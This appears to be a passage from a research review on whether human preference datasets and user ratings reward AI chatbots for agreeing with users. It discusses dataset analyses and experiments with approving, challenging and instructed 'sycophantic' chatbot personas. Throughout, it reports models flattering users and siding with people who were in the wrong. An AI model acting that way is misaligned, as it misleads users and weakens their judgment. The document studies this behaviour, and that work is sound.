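Both analyses could find only what the researchers had thought to ask about. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features. They analysed seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, in four steps:

1. They converted each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's.
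2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each of these differences using only a few features from a limited set. They allowed 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
3. They gave GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature was strong and had it describe the difference in words. A smaller model then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions that matched the feature reliably.
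4. They ran a logistic regression for each feature, holding the difference in length between the answers constant, to estimate how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning.

Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting most consistently predicted people's choices across datasets. Agreement with the user does not appear among the features in the main results. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, raters favoured direct advice over clarifying questions by 7 points, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question counted against an answer by 14. This supports the more innocent explanation of the 19-point margin for framing, because GPT-4o could mistake an answer that deflects, or that asks the user what they mean, for one that resists the user's assumptions.

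A few features are related to agreement. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose between four answers to their own messages, optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points, and raters disliked answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms. On Reddit, critical answers did better than others. The votes there come from readers other than the poster, so the contrast may mean that people welcome criticism more when it is aimed at someone else. But the datasets also differ in topics and in who wrote the answers, and an answer can stress harms without contradicting the user.

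*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the same kind of network inside a preference model. Its examples of features that people reward include mathematical and programming content and attention to ethical matters such as privacy. Agreement isn't among these examples, but they are only a few of a very large number of features.

Agreement with the user is missing from these results, but that is weak evidence against an effect because Movva and colleagues' method is badly suited to finding one. It represents each answer without the message it replies to. An answer saying that the death penalty deters murder agrees with some users and contradicts others, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it agrees with the user who received it. The method could detect phrases such as "you're absolutely right", but it would miss most agreement expressed by simply taking the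 user's side.

The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because they expected correctness to dominate people's choices there. They kept doubtful cases, but the filter probably removed some conversations in which the user was plainly wrong. No method can detect a preference for agreement in pairs where both answers agree with the user equally. Movva and colleagues make this point about features in general, distinguishing the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express.

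The automatic features predict people's choices worst in HH-RLHF, where the earlier regression found an effect of agreement. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the features scored 0.587 on HH-RLHF and a preference model scored 0.789, so the features captured only about 30% of the model's improvement over guessing. In Chatbot Arena they captured 93%. The list of features therefore omits much of what made crowdworkers choose one answer over another in HH-RLHF.

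People's choices may depend partly on how an answer relates to the user's message. When Movva and colleagues gave a simpler predictor information about how the message and the answer combine, its score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, a larger gain than the average across datasets. Both agreement with the user and correctness depend on the message as well as the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers also need to know whether the user was right, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded in their 2026 analysis.

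## Preferred answers sorted by whether the user was right

Cases in which the user is wrong give the clearest evidence of whether raters reward agreement itself. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these cases in their regression, and Movva and colleagues probably filtered some of them out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta had a language model judge the claims in each user's message and then judge how the answers responded to them. Among analyses of existing preference datasets, theirs comes closest to testing whether people reward agreement with false statements.

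### How the grader scores agreement

The grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, followed written rules and 27 examples annotated by experts. It labeled each claim in a message as valid, partly valid (such as "Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet"), invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or based on faith or values. It also noted how open the user seemed to disagreement and how much harm a wrong response could do.

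It then sorted each answer into one of seven types, which give the agreeability score: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral (3), omission of a relevant concern (4), implicit validation (5) and explicit validation (6). An answer that silently goes along with a bad premise counts as agreeing, such as one that drafts a document exaggerating the user's qualifications without ever saying that the user is qualified. The win–loss margin depends only on which answer scored higher, so a 6 against a 5 counts the same as a 6 against a 0.

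The score doesn't depend on whether the user is right. The grader uses a separate flag for inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting. For example, an answer confirming that the Earth orbits the Sun scores 6 and gets no flag. A second flag marks inappropriate pushback, such as firmly disputing a true claim.

Messages averaged 2.1 to 2.5 claims, depending on the dataset. The researchers gave each message the worst validity label among its claims, and a message could belong to several content categories. The "invalid moral" messages therefore appear to be those with a moral claim and at least one invalid claim, which could be different claims.

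### Margins and ties

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those with at least one claim. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena provide pairs of answers. In Community Alignment, people chose one answer out of four, so the researchers paired each chosen answer with the three rejected ones. The last column of the table leaves out ties, so the figure for HH-RLHF is 35.5 / (35.5 + 24.9), or about 59%.

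| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer agrees more | Equally | Less | Margin | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose it about 59% of the time. That is slightly higher than the 56% for the strongest features in the 2023 regression, but the regression held the other features of the answers constant and the 59% figure does not. Some of the preference may therefore be for more helpful answers, since an answer that dodges the question scores only 2 or 3 for agreement.

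For Community Alignment, the researchers also found that people chose the single most agreeable of the four answers 5.3% of the time. People choosing at random would produce the same figure if about 21% of the sets had a single most agreeable answer. Without knowing how many sets did, we can't tell from this figure whether people favoured or avoided such answers.

The margins for inappropriate agreement are much smaller:

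| Dataset | Only the preferred answer flagged | Both or neither | Only the rejected answer flagged | Margin | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 84.8% | 6.4% | +2.3 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 80.3% | 8.8% | +2.0 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 86.8% | 6.5% | +0.1 | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues see this as a sign that the preference weakens when agreement is inappropriate, but much of the drop comes from ties. A flag with two values produces more ties than a score with seven, and the grader has no reason to flag either answer when the user's claim is true. When the grader flagged just one of the two answers, raters in HH-RLHF still chose the flagged one 58% of the time, almost as often as they chose the more agreeable answer in general. The preference weakened in Chatbot Arena, however, and disappeared in Community Alignment.

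The small margins in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are also unlikely to be due to sampling error. With this many pairs, the 95% intervals are roughly ±0.6 points for HH-RLHF and ±0.8 points for Chatbot Arena.

Raters more clearly disliked inappropriate pushback, in which an answer wrongly challenges the user. The margins were −2.5 in HH-RLHF, −4.1 in Chatbot Arena and −0.7 in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, these answers won 41%, 26% and 39% of the time respectively. Raters who care only about accuracy would also reject them, because they are wrong as well as disagreeing with the user.

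### Factual and moral claims

Breaking the pairs down by validity and content gives a more detailed picture. These are the agreeability margins, in points, for groups with more than 100 pairs:

| Claims in the message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
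| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude from these figures that raters prefer agreement mostly when it is appropriate, and that this weakens the theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The factual rows partly support this conclusion. In all three datasets, the margin is 3 to 6 points higher for valid factual claims than for contested ones, as one would expect if raters care about accuracy.

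However, a large margin on valid claims is not evidence against a preference for agreement, because the agreeing answer is also the accurate one. Only claims that call for correction can show whether raters prefer agreement or accuracy, and the results on those claims differ between the datasets. The largest margin in the table, +23.4, is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, the opposite of what the researchers' interpretation would predict. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer on such claims, and the margin was −7.7 on unsupported claims about the user's own character or abilities.

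The label "invalid moral claim" covers moral claims that evidence refutes, while claims based purely on values have their own label. Many of these messages probably mix a moral judgment with a factual mistake. For example, someone who believes that vaccines cause autism might condemn parents who vaccinate their children. The paper gives no group sizes for this table. If a group had only 100 pairs, half of them ties, the margin would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. The Chatbot Arena result would still be clearly positive, but the true margin in HH-RLHF, measured at +3.4, could easily be zero or negative.

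Contested claims, on which experts or reasonable people disagree, allow a cleaner comparison between facts and morals because neither side is simply wrong. Raters rewarded agreement more on contested moral claims than on contested factual ones in every dataset, by 4.9 points in HH-RLHF, 11.8 in Chatbot Arena and 2.2 in Community Alignment. Fewer ties on moral questions could produce the same pattern. The paper reports the share of ties for only one relevant group, the American annotators in Community Alignment, and in that group the difference remains when ties are excluded. These annotators chose the more agreeable answer 55% of the time on contested moral claims and 45% on contested factual ones, though there were only 342 moral and 684 factual pairs.

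A dataset that rewards agreement because users are mostly right can still cause problems in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a preference model may learn from it that agreement in general earns a high score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are over-represented among its high-scoring ones. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, since Yang, Zehr and colleagues found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

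### False factual claims

The most important group for this question is messages with false factual claims. The paper gives no margin for them in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, although the researchers must have the data, because the grader labelled both validity and content. It gives one only for the American annotators in Community Alignment:

| American annotators, factual claims | Pairs | Preferred answer agrees more | Equally | Less | Margin | Win rate without ties |
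|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 375 | 29.3% | 51.5% | 19.2% | +10.1 | 60% |
| Valid | 852 | 11.5% | 80.4% | 8.1% | +3.4 | 59% |

When two answers differed in how much they agreed with the user, these annotators chose the more agreeable one about 60% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. This is surprising, because raters who value accuracy should choose it less often when the user is wrong. If pairs that agreed equally are included, the preference for agreement appears three times as strong when the user was wrong. Nearly all of that difference arises because answers to a true claim usually agree with it equally.

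The sample is too small to establish this. If the 375 pairs were independent, the uncertainty in the margin would be:

standard error = √((0.293 + 0.192 − 0.101²) / 375) ≈ 0.036

95% interval = 10.1 ± 1.96 × 3.6, or about +3 to +17

But the pairs are not independent. They come from 125 choices, and each chosen answer appears in three pairs. If it is unusually agreeable, it will probably beat all three of its rivals on agreement. In the extreme case, where the three pairs always have the same result, there are really only 125 observations:

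standard error = √((0.293 + 0.192 − 0.101²) / 125) ≈ 0.062

95% interval = 10.1 ± 1.96 × 6.2, or about −2 to +22

The correct interval is somewhere between these two. For the 6.7-point difference between invalid and valid claims, the same calculation gives an interval of −1 to +14 points at its narrowest and −6 to +20 at its widest. Both include zero, so these figures cannot show that Americans reward agreement more when the user is wrong.

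The result may be even more uncertain because some of the 125 choices may concern the same message, in which case they cover fewer than 125 false claims. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that at least ten annotators judged the same answers in more than 2,500 cases. The result is also one of 16 for the American annotators, with margins from −14.2 to +12.1, nine of them negative. Among so many small groups, a few large margins will appear by chance. But the margins for unsupported factual claims (+7.2) and for invalid claims in messages about the user's own actions or work (+7.0) are also positive, though some messages may count in more than one group.

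The other two datasets, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, have a rough substitute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report margins for invalid claims of every kind among users who seemed open to disagreement. About 92% of HH-RLHF messages and 86% of Chatbot Arena messages contain a factual claim, so most messages in these groups probably do too. The share in Community Alignment is only 59%.

| Users open to disagreement | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
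|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
| Invalid claims | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

If, as before, agreement adds *a* points to an answer's margin and accuracy adds *c*, the first row is *a* + *c* and the second is *a* − *c*. In HH-RLHF, *a* is about 10 and *c* about 4. In Chatbot Arena, *a* is about 5 and *c* about 8, so visitors who seemed open to disagreement mostly preferred to hear that they were wrong, though agreement still seems to have helped an answer's margin. In Community Alignment, *a* is about 4 and *c* is practically zero.

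This estimate is crude because it assumes that the valid and invalid groups differ only in whether the user was right, when they also differ in topic and probably in their share of ties. A low *c* may also mean that raters didn't notice the mistake, which is likely in HH-RLHF, where the crowdworkers did little fact-checking.

### Users who want agreement

The grader rated openness as low when users were defensive or emotional, treated the matter as settled, or signalled that they wanted validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that people preferred agreement more strongly in these conversations. In Chatbot Arena, the margin on valid claims was 21.8 points for users with low openness and 13.4 for those with high openness. The corresponding margins were 19.3 and 13.9 in HH-RLHF, and 8.6 and 3.2 in Community Alignment.

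All the claims in this comparison were valid, so agreeing was accurate whether the user was defensive or open to criticism. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't easily explain why the margin was higher for defensive users. They may have valued agreement more, but their messages may also have drawn more varied answers, which would have led to fewer ties.

The pattern is less regular for other claims. On unverifiable claims, users with low openness had a much higher margin in Chatbot Arena (17.2 against 5.3), about the same margin in Community Alignment (−1.4 against −0.9), and a lower margin in HH-RLHF (5.6 against 8.4). On contested claims, Community Alignment's margin was lower for users with low openness (6.2) than for those with medium openness (11.6). Only Chatbot Arena shows the expected order in all three cases. Its visitors rate answers to their own messages, so any defensiveness in the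 conversation can carry over into the ratings, while the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF were partly playing a role. This could explain the difference between those two datasets, but probably not Community Alignment's results, because its annotators also wrote their own messages.

The effect of stakes varies even more across datasets. High stakes meant that a wrong response could reasonably lead to serious harm, such as a danger to health, a large financial loss or a reinforced delusion. From low to high stakes, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and barely changed in Community Alignment, from 1.0 to 1.8.

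Refusals may be part of the reason. Chatbots often decline risky requests or respond with warnings, which the grader would probably score as less agreeable. Movva and colleagues found that visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly disliked refusals. Part of HH-RLHF, however, is meant to teach models to avoid harm, and there a refusal may well be the better answer. If the sample included that part, its high-stakes conversations could lower the margin. Both effects could occur even if raters didn't care whether the user was right.

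### How reliable the grader is

All of these results depend on a language model's grading. Three of the researchers labelled whether each of 299 answers contained inappropriate agreement, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 of them, or 92%. In the other 24 cases, it flagged an answer that most of the researchers considered acceptable. It also matched experts' labels on 92 of a further 99 examples.

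These tests cover single answers, but the margins depend on a harder judgment about which of two answers agrees more with the user. To check that judgment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the same pairs. On the 14,201 pairs that all three models graded, any two models gave the same verdict (A agrees more, B agrees more, or a tie) only 54% to 61% of the time. Kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was between 0.29 and 0.41, which is fair to moderate by convention. Many disagreements were about whether a pair was a tie.

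The overall margins nevertheless stayed positive under every grader:

| Grader | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +7.1 | +10.2 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +9.2 | +9.2 | +3.4 |

If the grader's mistakes are random, the true preference for agreement is stronger than the measured one. If it picked the wrong answer as more agreeable in one untied pair out of ten, a true win rate of 61% would be measured as 59%. If it were wrong in one pair out of four, a measured rate of 59% would mean a true rate of 68%. Mistakes that all three models share have a less predictable effect. If language models tend to rate the more helpful of two answers as more validating, the preference for agreement measured with any of the three will partly be a preference for helpfulness.

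The check with other graders covers only the overall margins. The breakdowns by validity, content and openness rely on Gemini 3 Flash Preview alone, and in the preference data it had to judge which claims were true. It also flagged inappropriate agreement in 42% of answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged it in 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31%. The graders evidently apply different standards, so using another one might change the margins for invalid claims considerably.

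### Why the datasets differ

Users were right more often in some of the three datasets than in others. HH-RLHF has a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena, which has more invalid claims and more users with low openness. These differences affect the overall margins, but they can't explain Community Alignment's small overall margin, because its margin is also small for valid factual claims alone (+4.1, compared with more than 14 in the other two datasets).

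Language and nationality don't explain the difference between the datasets either. Community Alignment's annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, while the other two datasets are almost entirely in English. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only the English part, the overall margin was even smaller, at +0.7. American annotators alone had a margin of +3.4 on valid factual claims, close to the figure for all five countries.

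The raters' instructions may matter more. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful answer, while visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever they prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have judged with values more explicitly in mind. This is plausible but untested, because the raters in the three datasets judged different answers. Testing it would require giving the same pairs of answers to similar people under different instructions.

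The answers also come from different sources. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, and the stronger one may both write better and agree more often with users who are right. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had a single model write all four answers at once and told it that they should "represent diverse values". This removes differences in quality between models, so the dataset's small margin may be closer to the effect of agreement alone. The instruction probably also explains some of the ties, since the model was asked to vary the values in its answers but wasn't asked to vary how far they accept the user's claim.

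Because of that design, the agreeability score could also miss cases where people in Community Alignment favour answers that match their own beliefs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and one answer offers comfort through faith while another gives secular advice about healing. Neither disputes anything the user wrote, so the grader would have little reason to score one higher, but a religious person might choose the first because it fits her beliefs.

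In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues offered answers written to reflect opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. But they worked out each person's position from the answers the person chose. To test whether people choose answers that match their values, the researchers would have needed to measure those values separately.

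## Experiments on opinions and personal conduct

Experimenters can write the answers or instruct a chatbot how to behave, then randomly assign participants to different versions, which researchers who analyse existing preference datasets cannot do. Several teams have run such experiments on personal disputes and policy questions, most of which facts cannot settle.

### Disputes with other people

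*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In each experiment, participants rated advice that either approved or disapproved of how someone had behaved in a conflict.

Two of the experiments used written scenarios based on four posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the posters. The disputes concerned relatives, household duties, childcare and social expectations. Participants imagined being the poster and read one reply, without knowing the readers' verdict.

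The agreeing reply was GPT-4o's original reply. To make the disagreeing one, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper, that they had GPT-4o rewrite its reply to follow the Reddit readers' arguments while keeping the original style. Participants therefore read opposite verdicts in similar prose, and the disagreeing reply gave reasons for its verdict.

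In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had recruited 1,713 people and kept only the roughly half who could recall something very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They gave the model hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

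Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the advice and how likely they were to return with similar questions, both from 1 to 7. They also completed two scales from 0 to 7, one for performance trust (qualities such as being capable and dependable) and one for moral trust (qualities such as truthfulness and goodwill). The table gives the estimated gain in points from agreeing with the participant, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two experiments are each named after the other factor the researchers varied.

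| Rating | Tone experiment (804 people, scenarios) | Label experiment (801 people, scenarios) | Live experiment (800 people, own conflicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Intention to return | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Performance trust | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
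| Moral trust | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

All twelve estimates favour agreement, and none of the intervals includes zero. Cheng and colleagues put the gain in quality at 9% to 15%. In the tone and live experiments, the intention to return rose by 13% and trust by 6% to 9%. These percentages depend partly on how researchers number the scale. In the live experiment, the disapproving chatbot averaged about 5.1, so a gain of 0.46 points is 9%. If the seven options had been numbered from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would have produced a gain of 11%.

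The scenarios come closer than the live conversations to testing inappropriate agreement, because Reddit readers had judged the posters to be in the wrong. But the participants only imagined behaving this way, and some may have agreed with the readers from the start. In the live experiment people had a real stake, but the chatbot had only their account, and some of them had surely behaved well. The disapproving chatbot was unfair to those people. It also never changed its verdict, whatever they told it, and people could reasonably dislike that in an adviser. Agreement raised the ratings in both experiments, despite their different weaknesses.

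Participants who received approving advice also judged themselves more in the right, by 2.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7 in the tone experiment, 1.55 in the label experiment and 1.03 in the live one. They were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points respectively. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving advice.

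These shifts may have narrowed the gap in rated quality, because some people who received the disapproving advice probably agreed with it by the time they rated it. The results resemble those of Guess and Coppock's experiment on capital punishment, in which people rated contrary evidence lower even though it shifted their beliefs.

Cheng and colleagues compared only approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. The ratings therefore can't show whether approval raised them or disapproval lowered them. However, the agreeing chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The team had tested 11 such models, and on average they sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes in which readers had blamed the poster. The live experiment thus roughly compared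 a chatbot like those people already use with one that disapproved of everything they did.

### Warmer replies and human advisers

In the tone experiment, each verdict came in two styles, one neutral and machine-like, the other casual and personal, like a message from a close friend. The casual style had no significant overall effect on any of the four ratings, and it didn't change how far the advice influenced participants' view of who was right. This suggests that participants weren't responding mainly to friendliness.

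The one exception was moral trust, which agreement raised by 0.57 points less in the warm style than in the neutral one, although the interval for this difference runs from −1.14 to almost exactly zero. The 0.61-point gain in the table appears to describe the neutral replies. If so, warm agreement raised moral trust by only about 0.04 points. A friendly reply may seem well-meaning even when it tells people they were wrong.

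There is a hint of the same pattern in the quality ratings. Cheng and colleagues report an average gain of 9% in the tone experiment. A gain of 0.64 points could be 9% only if the disapproving replies had scored about 7 out of 7, so the 0.64 must also describe the neutral style alone, and the gain in the warm style must have been smaller. The difference between the two styles was not statistically significant, but with about 200 people reading each combination of verdict and style, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

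The label experiment used the neutral replies again. An AI had written all of them, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and told the others that an AI system had. The human label raised ratings of quality by 0.64 points, the intention to return by 0.67, performance trust by 0.56 and moral trust by 1.09. For moral trust, the label had a larger effect than whether the reply agreed with the participant (0.68). The label did not significantly affect how far the reply changed participants' views of the dispute.

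People also didn't seem to recognise the agreeing chatbot's bias. Participants often described it as objective, fair or honest, and Cheng and colleagues found that such comments were about as common as they were for the disapproving chatbot. In the label experiment, people who considered their adviser more objective were more strongly swayed by approval. So a user who values impartial advice may still give a high rating to a chatbot that would have approved of almost anything.

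### Choices made before the advice

Cheng and colleagues asked participants how right they had been only after they had received the advice, whereas Atakan Atamer, Olivia Pinto and colleagues at the University of Michigan recorded participants' choices before the AI responded. According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, a report from the university on their study, 482 American adults each considered one of three dilemmas with no objectively right answer. The dilemmas were about a conflict between a partner and the family, whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and whether to voice a preference that friends didn't share. Participants made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. An AI then agreed with their reasoning or challenged it.

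Participants whom the AI challenged were more likely to see it as machine-like and poor at understanding emotions, and they were less interested in using AI for similar conversations. This fits the lower intention to return in the other experiments. In this experiment, though, the researchers knew what each person had decided, and the dilemmas had no accepted answer that would make either response better.

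The effect on people's views was different. In the Michigan experiment, agreement made participants more confident in their choices, but a challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence. In the Reddit scenarios, disapproving advice left people thinking much worse of the conduct than approving advice did. There was no neutral condition, so approving advice alone could have produced that gap, as the Michigan result would suggest. People may also be less willing to reconsider a choice they have just made than the conduct of a stranger they are asked to imagine being.

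### The ordinary chatbot as a comparison

Braden Hall and William Hart added a condition that these experiments lacked, an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes their experiment, which was published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of the 438 participants picked a problem in a relationship they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the participant's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model in its standard form.

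People who talked with the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart treated as a sign of greater mental effort. The standard chatbot had much the same effects on enjoyment and effort as the affirming one.

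The participants who felt they had learned something may not have. Lee points out that Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision afterwards. Still, a company surveying these users would rate the affirming chatbot higher if it asked whether they had enjoyed the conversation, but lower if it asked whether they had learned anything.

The similarity between the standard and affirming chatbots also helps to interpret the results despite the missing neutral condition. If ordinary chatbots already agree with people about as much as people like, adding more agreement will raise ratings little, while reducing it will lower them.

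### Discussions of policy

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with political opinions and with several degrees of agreement. They created four versions, or personas, of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model:

- The objective persona put accuracy first. Its instructions told it to correct mistakes directly, to point out weak reasoning even when nobody asked, and to change its position only for a good reason.
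- The baseline persona had no added instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona never told users that they were wrong, and gave way whenever they objected.

The researchers first ran all four personas on standard tests. The personas scored about the same on a general knowledge exam, 53% to 54%, but differed in how often they agreed with the user. On questions about the field of language research, the objective persona's answers matched the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the baseline's 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona's 89.5%. With two options per question, a model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time.

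In the main experiment, 200 Americans recruited online each talked with one chatbot persona about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They gave their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each conversation. They then used five-point scales to rate how respectfully the chatbot had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were with the conversation.

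The next table compares the personas' behaviour with those ratings. Naveed and Fain measured behaviour by applying the ELEPHANT measures of emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing to more than 8,000 prompts per persona. The ratings are differences from the baseline persona. For the two sycophantic personas, these differences were calculated by subtraction, using the published comparisons with the objective persona.

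| Persona | Validates the user | Accepts the user's framing | Respect, compared with baseline | Satisfaction, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 20% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Baseline | 78% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 59% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 72% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

Participants rated the objective persona well below the other three on respect and satisfaction. They also trusted it less than the baseline, by 0.52 points (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78). But they rated the sycophantic personas no higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. Approval was much higher when acceptance of the user's framing was 50% rather than 20%, but was no higher still at 72%.

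One reason may be that the ratings had little room to rise. The baseline persona averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, and the hard-sycophantic persona averaged 4.47 for respect. Each persona also had only about 50 participants. Judging by the width of the published intervals, the hard-sycophantic persona's true advantage over the baseline could be up to about 0.3 points for respect and 0.15 for satisfaction. A more demanding scale or a larger sample might reveal a small benefit from extra flattery.

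The objective persona was also terser. Its instructions were to skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, while the sycophantic personas were instructed to be warm. Naveed and Fain therefore can't say how much of the lower approval was a reaction to disagreement and how much to the way the persona expressed it. Their tests of the personas also used prepared prompts, so the objective persona may have disagreed more or less often with the study's participants, many of whom probably held views that a careful adviser could accept.

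Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of the discussions, with no clear difference between personas. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of conversations with the objective persona and in 3.6% of those with the baseline. After adjusting for topic and initial views, the odds of losing confidence were about five times as high with the objective persona (95% interval 1.9 to 13.6), though across all four personas the evidence for a difference was borderline. Opinions became stronger in 19% of discussions with the objective persona and in 26% to 28% of those with the others. So the objective persona, which had the lowest ratings, may have done the most to make people reconsider, although losing confidence is an improvement only if they had been too confident before.

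In Naveed and Fain's experiment, opinions strengthened no more often with the sycophantic personas than with the baseline. They contrast their work with an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025), in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The proposals in Naveed and Fain's experiment were milder than many political disputes, and their baseline was already fairly agreeable.

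### Feedback on people's own writing

Naveed and Fain ran a second experiment with the same four personas and had 198 other people write two emails. One was a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and the other was a request for a property manager to deal with noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a draft alone, asked the chatbot for feedback at least twice and made all the revisions themselves. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded the first and last drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which persona had given the feedback.

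The emails improved by 0.34 points with the objective persona, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic one, 0.29 with the baseline and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one. After accounting for the quality of the first drafts, the researchers detected no difference between the personas in the quality of the final emails. Emails grew by about 15 words on average after the objective persona's feedback, compared with 7 to 9 words for the others, but only the difference from the soft-sycophantic persona was statistically clear.

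The published results contain no user ratings of the feedback, so they don't show whether people preferred praise for their writing. A company that chose the persona users rate higher would have lost nothing measurable on this task, but the task was easy for many of the participants, 64% of whom described their English as advanced. A short email about headphones also gives writers little chance to make a serious mistake that flattery could hide.

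The personas may also have differed less on this task than their names suggest. In a separate test, Naveed and Fain had each persona comment on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without the user claiming to have written them. When the two comments differed in how positive they were, the supposed writer got the more positive one 64% of the time from the objective persona, and 80% to 81% of the time from the other three. The baseline chatbot therefore favored writers about as much as the two personas instructed to flatter.

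### Effect sizes on a common scale

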